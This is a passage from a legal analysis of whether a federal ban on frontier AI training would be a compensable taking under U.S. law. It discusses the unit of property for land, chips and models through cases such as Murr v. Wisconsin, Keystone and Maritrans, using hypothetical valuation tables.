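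The Federal Circuit's decision in *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (2008) is a closer parallel. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress made airport security screening a federal responsibility, which ended Huntleigh's business of screening passengers for airlines. Huntleigh recovered nothing, because Congress had frustrated its business expectations without taking its contracts or its business. That result was harsher than a training ban would usually produce, since federal employees took over Huntleigh's work.

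Suppose a ban reduces the value of the company in the earlier example from $300 billion to $200 billion. Much of the $100 billion loss could be profit that investors expected from models nobody had trained yet. The company could not claim those profits as a separate item of property, but it could use expected earnings as evidence of what its chips and buildings were worth before the ban.

### Is frontier training part of owning a chip?

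More ambitiously, government lawyers could concede that the company plainly owns its chips but deny that this ownership ever included a right to train frontier models. That argument would defeat even a claim for the chips. The Federal Circuit accepted arguments of this kind in two fishing cases.

In *Conti v. United States* (2002), a fisherman had a federal permit to catch Atlantic swordfish and owned a boat and drift gillnets, long nets that hang in the water. In 1999 the government banned those nets for swordfish fishing. The court held that the permit was not property, because Conti could not sell it or use it to exclude other fishermen, and the government could revoke it. Conti still owned the boat and nets, and the right to catch swordfish with them had depended on the permit.

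The owner in *American Pelagic Fishing Company v. United States* (2004) had spent about $40 million on the *Atlantic Star*, a 369-foot trawler, to catch mackerel and herring. In 1997, after the company had obtained its permits, Congress cancelled them and set limits on vessel size and engine power that in practice affected only that ship. The Court of Federal Claims awarded the company about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that owning the ship did not include a right to fish in federal waters. Congress had asserted control over those fisheries in 1976, long before the company bought the vessel.

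In a case over a training ban, the government would compare the chips to the trawler in *American Pelagic* and frontier training to the closed fishery. The comparison is appealing, particularly because chips have other uses, but *American Pelagic* depended on a law already in force when the owner invested. A company that bought chips in 2025 needed no federal permit to train a large model on them. It was also running its own machines on electricity it had paid for, rather than drawing on a public resource like a fish stock.

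The Federal Circuit has also recognized limits to the argument. In *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003), a shipping company challenged a law that phased out its single-hull oil barges. The government argued that the company had no protected interest because Congress had regulated such vessels for so long. The court rejected that argument but ruled against the company under the *Penn Central* test. Chips bought before any ban seem closer to those barges than to the *Atlantic Star*, because a chip's value comes mostly from the right to run lawful computations on it.

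An older Supreme Court case, *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), gives the government a better answer for existing chips. Kansas banned making alcoholic drinks in the 1880s, after Peter Mugler had built a brewery. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Court upheld the law without compensation, reasoning that a ban on using property in ways the legislature validly finds harmful is not a taking. *Mahon* and *Lucas* later narrowed that principle, especially where a regulation leaves land with no value. *Mugler* still supports the view that a state may shut down a dangerous activity without paying for the equipment, even if the activity was lawful when the owner invested.

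The owner of existing chips would probably pass the threshold, because the chips are protected property and no permit system limited their use when the owner bought them. The owner would have more trouble claiming the right to do the forbidden training as a separate item of property, the way the coal company claimed its support right, because nobody could sell the right to train apart from the hardware.

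The answer could change for chips that companies buy after a new law takes effect. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define what "entitlement" an AI lab has to develop models, and when it begins. They were writing about due process, but *American Pelagic* gives the advice more force in takings law. If Congress first enacted a licensing statute under which nobody had a right to train above a given scale, companies that bought chips afterwards would buy them without that right. After four years, a company that replaced a fifth of its chips each year would have bought four-fifths of them under the new law.

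### Who would bring the claim

Private contracts often determine who bears the loss. Suppose a cloud company rents a building full of chips to a developer for $120 million a year, with seven years left on the agreement when the ban begins. If the developer must keep paying, it bears the loss and the cloud company may have none. If the agreement lets the developer leave when the law changes, and the cloud company finds a new tenant at $70 million a year, the cloud company loses $50 million a year, or $350 million over the seven years before discounting. It should still base its claim on the building and chips, using the lost rent to show how far their value fell, because *Omnia* would be an obstacle to a claim for the rental agreement itself.

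*Armstrong v. United States* (1960) gives lenders a stronger precedent than one might expect. Suppliers had liens on unfinished Navy boats, which gave them a right to be paid out of the boats' value. When the builder defaulted, the government took the boats, which made the liens impossible to enforce. Burnham and colleagues note that the Supreme Court found a taking because the suppliers had compensable property before the government destroyed the liens and none afterwards.

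A training ban would not normally have that effect. Suppose a lender is owed $600 million and has a lien on chips worth $1 billion, and the ban halves their value. The loan becomes riskier because the chips would cover only $500 million of the debt, but the lien survives and the lender can still seize them if the borrower defaults. *Armstrong* would help the lender much more if officials confiscated or destroyed the chips.

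Chip makers would probably have the weakest claims. Their unsold chips and secret designs are property, but their main loss would be future orders, and they would be unlikely to recover for those under either *Omnia* or *College Savings Bank*.

| Claimant | What it owns | Losses it probably cannot claim separately | Its best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Any chips and buildings it has bought; unexpired leases; secret weights and methods | Profits from untrained models; power contracts it no longer needs | Lost value of chips bought before the ban; weights it must destroy |
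| Cloud landlord | Land, data centers and the chips it rents out | Rent from tenants who leave because of the ban | Lost value of the buildings and chips |
| Chip maker | Unsold chips and secret designs; patents, though their protection under the clause is doubtful | Future sales and cancelled orders | Lost value of unsold chips that suit only forbidden training, if any exist |
| Lender | The debt and a lien on chips or buildings | A higher risk of default; a fall in the value of the collateral | A lien made worthless when officials seize or destroy the collateral |

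## Choosing the unit of property for land and data centers

Suppose a company owns a training hall, an inference hall next door and the electrical substation that powers both, each on its own lot. If a ban closes the training hall, a court has to decide whether to measure the loss against one lot or all three. The Supreme Court has never adopted a simple rule for this, so judges have a good deal of discretion. But its decisions don't let an owner define the property as only the thing the regulation restricts, or let the government count everything the owner has in the neighborhood.

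### The tower above Grand Central

New York City designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark in August 1967. Five months later its owner, the railroad Penn Central, signed a 50-year lease letting the developer UGP Properties build an office tower on top. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), UGP promised the railroad $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards. The tower would have displaced shops that brought in $700,000 to $1 million a year, so the railroad stood to gain at least $2 million a year after construction.

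The city's landmarks commission rejected two plans by the architect Marcel Breuer. The first would have put a 55-story tower on the terminal's roof, and the commission called the tower "nothing more than an aesthetic joke". The second would have required tearing down part of the building, including the 42nd Street facade.

The owners argued that the city had taken their air rights, whatever the rest of the property was worth. Justice William Brennan, writing for six justices, called that argument "quite simply untenable". The Court had already upheld limits on how high owners could build, how deep they could dig and how close to the street they could put a wall. Each of those limits bars all use of some space, so each would have been a taking on the owners' theory. Brennan treated the city tax block as the property. The railroad could still run its station there, rent out space and, on the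 record before the Court, earn a reasonable return. It could also transfer its unused air rights to at least eight nearby parcels.

A company that had planned to add a larger training hall to a working data center would be in much the same position as the railroad. It would lose a profitable addition but keep the business it already ran on the site.

New York's highest court had looked well beyond the tax block. The railroad also owned nearby hotels and office buildings, including the Biltmore and the Waldorf-Astoria, and the court reasoned that some of their income should count as the terminal's. The Supreme Court upheld the result without relying on that reasoning, so it did not decide how far the relevant property could extend beyond a single site.

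### Two percent of the coal

*Keystone* (1987) concerned a Pennsylvania law of 1966 that barred coal companies from damaging homes, cemeteries and public buildings by making the ground sink. State regulators generally required the companies to leave half the coal beneath a protected structure. The opinions, which the Utah Property Rights Ombudsman (2013) reproduces, give figures for 13 mines. The companies had to leave just under 27 million tons in place, out of more than 1.46 billion:

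27 million / 1,460 million ≈ 1.8%

The companies wanted the Court to treat the 27 million tons as the property, which would have made the loss 100%. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority of five, held that those tons "do not constitute a separate segment of property". He pointed out that under the companies' theory, an owner could call any rule that keeps buildings back from the property line a taking of the empty strip. He also noted that the companies could profitably mine only about 75% of their underground coal. The 27 million tons left in place come to roughly 2.5% of that smaller amount.

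The companies also relied on the support right, a separate property interest under Pennsylvania law that had helped the coal company in *Mahon*. Stevens replied that the right had value only together with the coal or the surface, and that earlier takings cases had not depended on whether state law let an owner sell a segment separately. His reasoning is a problem for an AI company that hopes to create a separate item of property by contract, for instance by selling a partner the "training rights" to a data hall.

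*Keystone* helps the government less than the percentages suggest. The coal companies challenged the law on its face, without presenting evidence of its effect on particular mines, and never claimed that any mine had become unprofitable. An AI company that sued after a ban, with accounts showing the ban's effect on a particular data hall, would have a better evidentiary record.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting for four justices, thought the 27 million tons were plainly an identifiable piece of property, because "the right to coal consists in the right to mine it". The state would have had to pay if it had seized that coal, and he thought a ban on every use of it was no different to the owner. He would also have treated the support right as its own unit, since state law defined it that way. His argument is strongest for property with only one use. Coal that has to stay in the ground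 is worth nothing to its owner, but a training hall still has floor space, cooling and a power connection usable for other computing.

### Footnote seven

Justice Antonin Scalia joined Rehnquist's dissent, and five years later he wrote the majority opinion in *Lucas*. South Carolina had barred David Lucas from building houses on his two beachfront lots. In the opinion's seventh footnote (reprinted in Utah Department of Commerce, 2013), Scalia admitted that the total-taking rule did not tell courts which property to measure the loss against. If a rule bars a developer from building on 90% of a rural tract, for example, a court could find a total loss of the restricted portion or a partial loss of the whole tract. Scalia noted that the Court had reached opposite results in *Mahon* and *Keystone* on nearly identical laws.

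He was firmer about how large the unit could be, calling the New York court's reliance on the railroad's other holdings "extreme" and "unsupportable". He also suggested that the choice of unit might depend on how far state law had recognized and protected the interest the owner claimed to have lost. That approach would help an owner with a separately recorded lot, but probably not one who claimed a separate right to train large models.

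The footnote did not settle how to choose the unit of property, because Lucas owned his lots outright and the trial court had found each of them worthless. Justice David Souter considered that finding "highly questionable". He would have dismissed the case because he thought the Court could hardly explain what counts as a total loss while accepting a doubtful example of one.

The Court has since also refused to divide property by time. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it declined to treat a 32-month halt on development as a total taking of those 32 months. By the same reasoning, the owner of an AI training hall could not treat a temporary pause as a total loss of the months it lasted.

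### Two lots on the St. Croix

The Court gave its fullest answer in *Murr v. Wisconsin*. In 1960 the Murr parents bought Lot F, on the St. Croix River, and built a small cabin there. The next year they transferred the lot to the family's plumbing company. In 1963 they bought the neighboring Lot E in their own names.

In 1976 Wisconsin adopted rules to protect the river. The rules barred owners from building on a lot as a separate site unless it had at least one acre of land suitable for development. Each of the Murrs' lots covered about 1.25 acres, but a steep bluff ran through them, and even together they had only 0.98 acres of buildable land. The rules exempted small lots whose owners did not also own the adjoining land, but a merger rule barred anyone who owned two adjoining small lots from selling or developing them separately.

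The exception protected the lots while the plumbing company owned one and the parents owned the other. The four Murr children then received Lot F in 1994 and Lot E in 1995, which gave both lots the same owners and triggered the merger rule. About ten years later, they wanted to move the cabin and sell Lot E to pay for the work. The county refused permission, and they sued, claiming a taking of Lot E.

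The appraisals show what was at stake. The government's appraiser valued the two lots at $771,000 if the owners could build on each separately, and at $698,300 under the merger rule:

(771,000 − 698,300) / 771,000 ≈ 9.4%

The same appraiser valued Lot F with its cabin at $373,000. Subtracting that from $771,000 suggests that Lot E was worth roughly $398,000 as a separate building site. The Murrs' appraiser put Lot E at $40,000 if nobody could build on it:

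(398,000 − 40,000) / 398,000 ≈ 90%

The second calculation is rough because it combines figures from two appraisers. The $40,000 figure also assumed that the Murrs could sell Lot E separately, which the merger rule did not allow, so they could argue that the true loss was higher. Still, changing the unit raised the loss from under a tenth to around nine-tenths.

### The three factors

Justice Anthony Kennedy (2017) wrote for a majority of five, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Alito dissented, and Justice Gorsuch took no part.

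Both sides had asked for a simple rule. Wisconsin wanted state law to define the property, which would have made the two lots one property because the state had merged them. Kennedy objected that a state could then protect itself from claims by passing a law that combined an owner's scattered holdings. The Murrs wanted a presumption that lot lines define the property. Kennedy answered that states also create lot lines, and that in some places owners can move them with little oversight, so an owner who expected a regulation could redraw the lines to make the loss look total.

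The majority instead asked whether a reasonable owner would expect the holdings to count as one parcel or several. Courts apply this objective test by considering three factors.

The first factor is how state and local law treats the land, particularly how the law divides it. Courts should give "substantial weight" to this treatment, including any reasonable restriction that was in force before the owner acquired the land. Wisconsin's merger rule supported treating the Murrs' two lots as one parcel. The rule served a legitimate purpose, many local governments had similar rules, and it applied to the Murrs only because they had voluntarily brought both lots under common ownership after 1976.

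The second factor is the land's physical characteristics, including how the tracts relate to each other and what surrounds them. The Murrs' lots touched along their longest edge, and their narrow, rough ground limited their possible uses. They also lay on a river that governments had regulated long before the children became owners.

The third factor is the value of the property under the regulation, especially whether the restricted land makes the owner's other land more valuable. Lot E gave the family more privacy, space for recreation and choice of where to build. Kennedy compared the value of the combined lots, $698,300, with the sum of their values as separate regulated lots, $413,000. He took the difference of about $285,000 as evidence that the lots should be treated as one property. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on the $40,000 figure, which Kennedy declined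 to endorse.

Once the Court treated both lots as one property, the Murrs had neither a total taking nor a *Penn Central* claim. They could still build a larger house, the property had lost less than 10% of its value, and the rules were in place before they owned it.

### Roberts, Thomas and the critics

Roberts did not object to the result, and he accepted that the Murrs could probably still make good use of both lots. But he thought the majority had done the analysis in the wrong order. In his view, state law defines the boundaries of each lot, and except in the most unusual cases those boundaries should define the property. A court could consider the neighboring land later, when deciding whether the regulation had gone too far. He would have sent the case back to the Wisconsin courts to decide whether the lots were legally distinct under ordinary state property law.

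He illustrated the danger with a buyer who acquires two neighboring lots, one of them beside a beach, from different sellers. The state discovers that turtles nest on the beach and forbids any development or recreation on the lot beside it. If that lot is considered alone, the owner has a strong claim of a total taking. Under the majority's test, the government can argue that the two lots are one parcel, and if it succeeds, the owner is left with the *Penn Central* test.

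Roberts mainly objected to counting the government's interests twice, which he called "clear double counting to tip the scales in favor of the government". A court would first decide that the owner should have expected a reasonable regulation and define the parcel to match. It would then find the regulation reasonable partly because the loss is small compared with that parcel. Roberts also thought the factors gave lower courts little guidance, since the same two lots might be one parcel in a dispute over one regulation and two in a dispute over another.

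The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also noted the complexity, describing the result on its page about *Murr v. Wisconsin* as a "complex, multi-factor test". The law professor Robert Glicksman was more favorable, and in his response to the case called it the Court's most comprehensive answer so far.

The majority argued that any fixed line would let one side choose the answer in advance. Lot lines would favor owners who divided their land, and state merger laws would favor the government. Roberts replied that judges could easily spot an owner or a state that changed the lines to win a lawsuit. He is probably right about crude cases, but companies often divide land for ordinary reasons such as financing, and a judge may struggle to tell whether that reason or the wish to win a lawsuit came first.

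The double-counting objection is strong in *Murr* because the merger rule was both the regulation the family challenged and a reason for treating the lots as one. It would be weaker in a challenge to a federal training ban, which would restrict a kind of computing without changing lot lines. A court would have to rely on local records that predate the ban for evidence about the parcel. The objection would be strong again if Congress defined a regulated "facility" to include every building a company controlled and the government then argued that the facility was the unit of property. Kennedy's warning about laws that combine scattered holdings would then apply directly.

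In *Murr v. Wisconsin*, Thomas joined Roberts's dissent and also wrote his own. He wanted the Court to reconsider whether regulatory takings had any basis in the Constitution's original meaning. He cited an article whose title suggests that the Fifth Amendment may not protect owners against regulatory takings, although the Fourteenth may. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, so if the Court accepted that theory, an AI company's claim against a federal ban could fail before anyone chose a denominator.

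Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer have left the Court since 2017, so a company with enough money at stake might ask the justices to adopt Roberts's rule.

### One forgotten lot in Florida

The Federal Circuit had developed its own approach before *Murr*. It depends mainly on what the owner expected to do with the land and whether the owner treated several lots as a single economic unit. The clearest example is Chief Judge Randall Rader's 2013 decision in *Lost Tree Village Corporation v. United States*.

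In 1968, Lost Tree agreed to buy about 2,750 acres on Florida's Atlantic coast. Over the next 25 years it developed roughly 1,300 of them into a gated community with golf courses, a beach club and a hotel. It also owned a 4.99-acre wetland lot, later called Plat 57. It put no water or sewer lines there and did not include the lot in its plans, not even as open space. The company was essentially unaware that it owned Plat 57 until it listed its leftover properties in 1995.

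In 2002 Lost Tree realized it could profitably build a house on the lot and applied to fill 2.13 acres of wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers refused in 2004, partly because the company had already made "very reasonable use of its land" in the community.

At trial the government argued that the relevant property was the whole community, while Lost Tree argued that it was only Plat 57. The judge combined Plat 57 with a nearby lot and some scattered wetlands the company still owned. Measured against that combined property, the loss was 58.4%, which the judge found too small for a taking under the *Penn Central* test. The Federal Circuit reversed. Rader wrote that common ownership and a shared neighborhood were not enough to join the lots, because the company had never treated Plat 57 as part of the same project.

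Using Plat 57 alone as the denominator, the trial court found a 99.4% loss in value and awarded $4,217,887.93. The Federal Circuit upheld the award, according to Justia's *Lost Tree Vill. Corp. v. United States* (2015). Lost Tree had recovered nothing for the same permit denial when the court used the larger parcel.

Rader also described earlier cases that show the court's approach. In one, the owner had bought 53 acres of upland and 9 acres of lake bottom at different times, but the court treated them as one parcel because the owner had planned a single project. In another, the owner had bought 311.7 acres in a single purchase and sold 261 of them before the relevant regulations existed. The court counted only the remaining 50.7 acres because the owner had never planned to develop the two parts as a unit.

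The Federal Circuit decided these cases before *Murr*, so they are not safe to rely on alone. In them, the court looked at what the particular owner did, while under *Murr* courts ask what a reasonable owner would expect. Both tests will often give the same result, because connecting two buildings and running them together is evidence under either one. The results could differ if a company kept separate plans for two halls that any outsider would regard as one campus.

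### A three-lot campus with one owner

The following hypothetical figures for the campus with two halls and a substation cover land, buildings and fixed equipment, but not chips. Before the ban, the lot with the training hall is worth $1 billion, the lot with the inference hall $800 million and the substation lot $200 million. After the ban, an outside buyer would pay $100 million for the training lot, and the other two lots keep their value.

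The lawyer first needs to collect the permits, the recorded easements and the conditions attached to any approval, because a zoning map showing three lots is not enough. If the county recorded three lots, taxes them separately and would let the owner sell any one of them, the first factor favors treating the training lot as its own unit. If the county approved all three under one site plan that requires the halls to share the substation, or if it forbids selling the lots separately, the factor favors the government.

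The lots look physically like one property, because they adjoin and neither hall can run at full capacity without the substation. If the halls also share cooling and network connections, the government's case is stronger. The government might also argue that the owner should have expected regulation, as the Murrs should have on a protected river. That argument seems weaker here, because in *Murr* the expectation came from the land's location, and a training ban would apply anywhere in the country.

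The third factor concerns the value of the three lots, which is $1.1 billion in total after the ban if they are valued separately. Suppose the campus as a whole is worth $1.4 billion, because the owner already has staff, power and a network next door and can convert the training hall to inference more cheaply than a stranger could. Like the $285,000 in *Murr*, the extra $300 million suggests that the lots should be treated as one property, and it also reduces the owner's loss.

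| Unit of property | Value before the ban | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lot alone | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | 90% |
| Training lot and substation lot | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion | 75% |
| All three lots, each valued separately | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion | 45% |
| All three lots, valued as one campus | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 30% |

A court would probably treat this campus as one parcel unless local records strongly supported treating the lots separately. The Federal Circuit's cases suggest that the result could change if the company built the inference hall first, bought the training lot years later for a different project and financed it separately. The company could then argue that it had never treated the two as a single economic unit, though documents promoting the whole site to lenders as an integrated campus would undermine that claim.

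Distance matters more than any of these details. If the inference hall were in another state, the two halls would no longer be physically connected, and the training hall would add little to the inference hall's value. Both *Murr* and *Lost Tree* would then support measuring the loss against the training site alone. A company with a remote site built only for large training runs therefore has a stronger takings claim for its land than a company that put training and inference on the same campus.

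Roberts's rule would not give the owner a total taking here, because the training lot alone has lost only 90% of its value. But it would raise the measured economic impact under the *Penn Central* test from 30% to 90%.

### The same campus with three owners

If each lot belongs to a different, unrelated company, a court has little basis for combining the lots, because *Murr* concerned the holdings of a single set of owners. The training company would measure its loss against its own lot, and the inference company would have no loss and no claim. The substation's owner might lose revenue if the training hall had been its largest customer, but that would look more like the frustrated contract in *Omnia* than a restriction on its land.

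The training company's loss may be less than 90% even if the lots have separate owners. Its neighbor can convert the hall for less than a stranger could, so it has a reason to bid more. If the neighbor could capture the full $300 million advantage, it might pay up to $400 million for the lot. The loss would then be between 60% and 90%, depending on how the two companies divided the gain. The Murrs didn't have this option because the merger rule stopped them from selling Lot E by itself.

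The case is harder if the owners are three subsidiaries of the same parent company. *Murr* gives the companies some support, since the courts generally assumed that the lots had stayed separate while the plumbing company owned one and the Murrs' parents owned the other. But that assumption concerned Wisconsin's merger rule, and no one asked the justices whether a family and its company should count as one owner under the Takings Clause. The government would point out that the subsidiaries share a parent company, and probably managers, loans and a common plan for the site, which is good evidence of a single economic unit under the Federal Circuit's approach.

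*Penn Central* also offers the subsidiaries only limited help. UGP, a separate company whose interest in the terminal was in building the tower, joined the railroad's suit, but the U.S. Supreme Court measured both companies' claims against the whole tax block. A subsidiary that only leased the training hall from its parent would face the same problem. One that owned the lot outright would have a better argument, because it would have its own recorded parcel and not just the right to make one use of someone else's.

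The date of the division would probably decide many of these cases. A parent that put each lot in a separate company in 2023, because different lenders financed them, has an ordinary business reason unrelated to the ban. If the parent moved the training hall into a new subsidiary a month before Congress voted, a judge would likely see the gamesmanship Kennedy warned about, and Roberts would have disregarded the division too.

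## Choosing the unit of property for chips, models and whole companies

County records show where one lot of land ends and the next begins, but nothing comparable exists for AI chips, which a company can move to another state and restart within days. The three factors in *Murr v. Wisconsin* concern how the law treats the land, its physical character and its value under the regulation, and the Supreme Court has never adapted them to movable property. A judge could still ask whether a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat the holdings as one property or several, using purchase orders, loan documents and network diagrams as evidence instead of deeds. Echeverria (2011) quotes a judge in a 1991 wetlands case who thought courts should identify the property "as realistically and fairly as possible".

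Suppose a company owns 100,000 identical AI chips worth $30,000 each. It uses 60,000 to serve customers and has linked the other 40,000 into a training cluster, with $400 million of network equipment that lets them all work on one model. After a ban, the market price of the chips falls by 30% because developers need fewer of them, and the value of the network equipment falls to $100 million. The company also has a half-trained model, worth $1 billion before the ban and $200 million afterwards. The table shows the loss for seven possible units, from narrow to wide.

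| Unit of property | Value before the ban | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to do the forbidden training on the cluster | $660 million | Nothing | 100% |
| One chip | $30,000 | $21,000 | 30% |
| The training cluster, with its network | $1.6 billion | $940 million | 41% |
| The half-trained model | $1 billion | $200 million | 80% |
| The fleet: all chips and the network | $3.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 35% |
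| The AI business | $60 billion | $48 billion | 20% |
| The corporate group | $300 billion | $288 billion | 4% |

One chip loses the same share of its value as 100,000 do, because the chips are identical and their price falls everywhere. Enlarging the unit of property therefore doesn't always reduce the proportional loss. An owner gains only by separating out something that the ban harms more than the rest, and the government gains only by adding something that the ban harms less.

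### Eagle feathers and the right to train

A ban on frontier AI would cause a total loss only if the unit of property is the right to train. The best argument for treating that right as a separate unit is that the company paid for it. Linking 40,000 chips costs far more than buying them, and the company spent that money mainly to train large models.

The Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is a serious obstacle to that argument. Federal regulations barred people from selling the feathers of eagles and other protected birds, even feathers they had lawfully obtained before the protection began. Traders in Native American artifacts, some of which contained such feathers, claimed a taking. Justice William Brennan accepted that the ban prevented the most profitable use of the artifacts. But he compared ownership to a bundle of rights and reasoned that, for an owner with a full bundle, "the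 destruction of one 'strand' of the bundle is not a taking". The traders could still keep the artifacts, transport them, give them away and leave them to their heirs, and they might be able to charge people to see them. Brennan also called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim, partly because judges are not especially good at predicting them.

The owner of training chips would be better off than the traders in *Andrus*, who could not sell their artifacts at all. The owner could still sell the chips, rent them out or use them for inference. But Brennan considered it crucial that the traders could still possess their property, so *Andrus* would help the government less if a ban forbade companies even to possess certain models, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. He also distinguished *Mahon* because the law there had physically kept the coal in the ground. A company that had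 to disconnect its chips would surely stress that distinction.

In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), a company objected to a law that made it pay into a pension plan it had left. The Court observed, in a passage Justice Kennedy later quoted in *Murr v. Wisconsin*, that any portion of property the government takes "is always taken in its entirety". The question is whether that portion is all of the relevant property or only part of it. A regulation's own terms therefore cannot define the unit of property. If Congress banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a company might claim that it had lost a right to train above 10^25. If the threshold were 10^26, the supposed property would be different, although the company would own the same things.

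### Conceptual severance and the market

In *The Liberal Conception of Property*, the legal scholar Radin (1988) called this move conceptual severance, because the owner separates the restricted right only in thought. Michelman had already seen that the same reasoning could turn almost any rule into a total taking.

Wiseman (2006), in *May the Market Do What Taking Jurisprudence Does Not*, offers owners a more limited argument. He accepts that an owner can't simply treat the lost value as the property. But he argues that if a state's property market lets people sell a segment separately, an owner should be able to bring a claim for that segment alone. He thinks it unprincipled to treat owners differently because of what else they own, as in the example of the one-acre and ten-acre owners.

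AI companies could point to existing markets for computing capacity. Developers reserve clusters for months or years and sign contracts for computing time to train particular models. A three-year reservation of 40,000 linked chips has its own price, and some holders may be able to resell it.

But this argument probably supports a separate claim for the cluster more than one for the right to train. A customer who reserves a cluster is buying time on machines that can usually also run inference, train smaller models or do scientific computing. Nobody trades a bare right to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A contract that allowed only frontier training would be closer to such a right, but a claim for the contract would probably fail, as the steel buyer's did in *Omnia*. *Keystone* also weakens the company's argument, because Pennsylvania's support right had its own market and the Court still did not treat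 it as a separate unit.

Wiseman replies that the Court has not been consistent. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corporation* (1982), it looked at the small space a cable company's equipment occupied on an apartment building, not at the whole building. But that case involved physical occupation, so it would help a chip owner only if officials occupied or took over part of the hardware. Wiseman also expects total losses to remain rare even if courts accept smaller units, because most regulated property keeps some use.

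### Eight oil barges

The most useful precedent on business equipment is the Federal Circuit's *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003). After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress passed a law giving owners of single-hull barges until fixed dates to refit them with double hulls or stop using them to carry oil. Maritrans sued over 37 barges and later dropped 22. The trial judge ruled on only eight. Maritrans had sold five of the eight, refitted one, started refitting another and lost one in a collision.

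The Court of Federal Claims pooled the eight barges. Using the company's figures, the judge put their value without the law at $93.8 million. Against that he set $81.5 million, made up of sale prices, insurance money and profits during the phase-out:

(93.8 − 81.5) / 93.8 ≈ 13.1%

The judge also listed the figures for each barge, so readers can work out what he would have found if he had treated each one as a separate property.

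| Barge | Value without the law | Value with the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritrans 192 | $14.7 million | $7.3 million | −50% |
| Ocean 244 | $17.6 million | $12.2 million | −31% |
| Ocean 255 | $18.5 million | $15.6 million | −16% |
| Ocean 155 | $12.4 million | $11.7 million | −6% |
| Ocean 96 | $6.6 million | $7.0 million | +5% |
| Ocean 135 | $9.4 million | $10.6 million | +13% |
| Ocean 115 | $8.1 million | $9.3 million | +14% |
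| Ocean 90 | $6.4 million | $7.9 million | +22% |
| All eight | $93.8 million | $81.5 million | −13% |

The two refitted barges together lost about $12.8 million, more than the net loss on all eight, because pooling let the gains on four barges cancel part of the losses on the others. Some of those gains may not be real, since the judge's column headings suggest that he compared expected profits after 2005 with sale prices plus profits earned before then, which are not comparable. The case is therefore better evidence of how courts group equipment than of how much Maritrans lost.

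On appeal, Maritrans argued that every barge would become worthless on its retirement date, so the court should consider the years after that date separately. The Federal Circuit refused and counted the income from earlier years. It relied on *Rith Energy*, in which a coal company that had mined some of its coal before losing its permit could not treat the remaining coal as a separate property. An AI company that had earned money from its chips for three years before a ban would probably have to count that income too.

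The courts did not expand the unit to include everything Maritrans owned, either. The eight barges accounted for $38.3 million of the roughly $240 million that the company had paid for its fleet in 1987. Maritrans also had four double-hulled barges when Congress passed the law, and it left them out of its claim. Double-hulled vessels made up about 16% of the fleet's capacity, according to a ruling reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1998). Adding those barges to the denominator would have reduced the percentage loss.

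*Maritrans* therefore suggests that a court would pool the affected equipment and leave out the rest of the business. It offers only limited support, though, because neither court explained why the eight barges should be pooled. Those eight were in the case because the trial judge thought the claims for the others were premature. The Federal Circuit disagreed about seven more, since the law fixed their retirement dates and left officials no discretion. By the same reasoning, a company could sue over chips it still owned if a ban clearly outlawed their use for training, but it might have to wait if an official could still grant a license.

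### From one chip to the corporate group

Treating each chip as a separate property has some support in Chief Justice Roberts's dissent in *Murr v. Wisconsin*. He argued that states create property rights in particular "things", which for land are plots with boundaries. A chip is plainly a thing, and its owner can sell it or borrow against it. But nobody trains a frontier model on one chip, so the loss on a single chip is a poor measure of what the company lost. This unit also doesn't help the owner, because it leaves out the network equipment and gives a loss of only 30%.

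An owner might instead claim for the network equipment alone, which loses 75% of its value. When the Federal Circuit discussed *Conti*, the swordfish case, it considered the fisherman's boat, nets and gear together, and noted that he could sell them or fish for something else. A court would probably group the network equipment with the chips it connects in the same way.

To an engineer, the cluster is the most natural unit. The company often buys it as one project, finances it with one loan and uses all of it on one task. *Lost Tree*, the case about the forgotten wetland lot, supports looking at how the owner actually used its property. But software can redraw a cluster's boundaries overnight. A company that used 40,000 chips for training on Monday might use half of them for customers on Tuesday, so the government could reasonably question why Monday's arrangement should define the unit of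 property.

That flexibility is the best argument for treating the whole fleet as the unit of property. If the company moves work among all its chips, a reasonable owner might see them as one pool of computing power. The argument is weaker if the company bought its chips at different times for separate projects, or keeps them in different states. *Maritrans* also weakens it, because the court in that case did not include every vessel the company owned.

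A model is easier to separate from a company's other property than a group of chips is. Customers pay for access to a particular model, and state law can protect its weights as a trade secret. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose secret ingredients. One judge in the majority treated disclosure as a total loss of the secrets, without counting the value left in the cigarette business. The other thought the total-taking rule applied only to land but still found a taking under the *Penn Central* test. The argument against separating models is that versions may share data, methods and even weights, and companies routinely replace old versions with new ones, so much of a withdrawn model's value may survive in its successor.

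The government can argue that the denominator should be the whole AI business, because chips, models and staff earn money only in combination. A ban might also make a company's existing models more valuable, because rivals could not release better ones, and it would seem odd to let the company claim for its chips while ignoring that gain. But the company can fairly reply that if it cannot claim expected profits as property under *College Savings Bank*, the government should not be able to add them to the denominator to make the loss look small.

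The corporate group is the hardest unit to defend. The government could cite Justice Brandeis's dissent in *Mahon*, but he was discussing coal land, not all of its owner's property. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Murr v. Wisconsin* that the lack of any "special relationship" between holdings may count against combining them. A chip cluster has no such relationship with a shopping website owned by the same parent company. A practical objection, raised in a separate opinion in *District Intown Properties Ltd. Partnership v. District of Columbia* (1999), is that large units make compensation less likely and so weaken the Takings Clause as a restraint on wasteful government action.

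### Anthropic's two models

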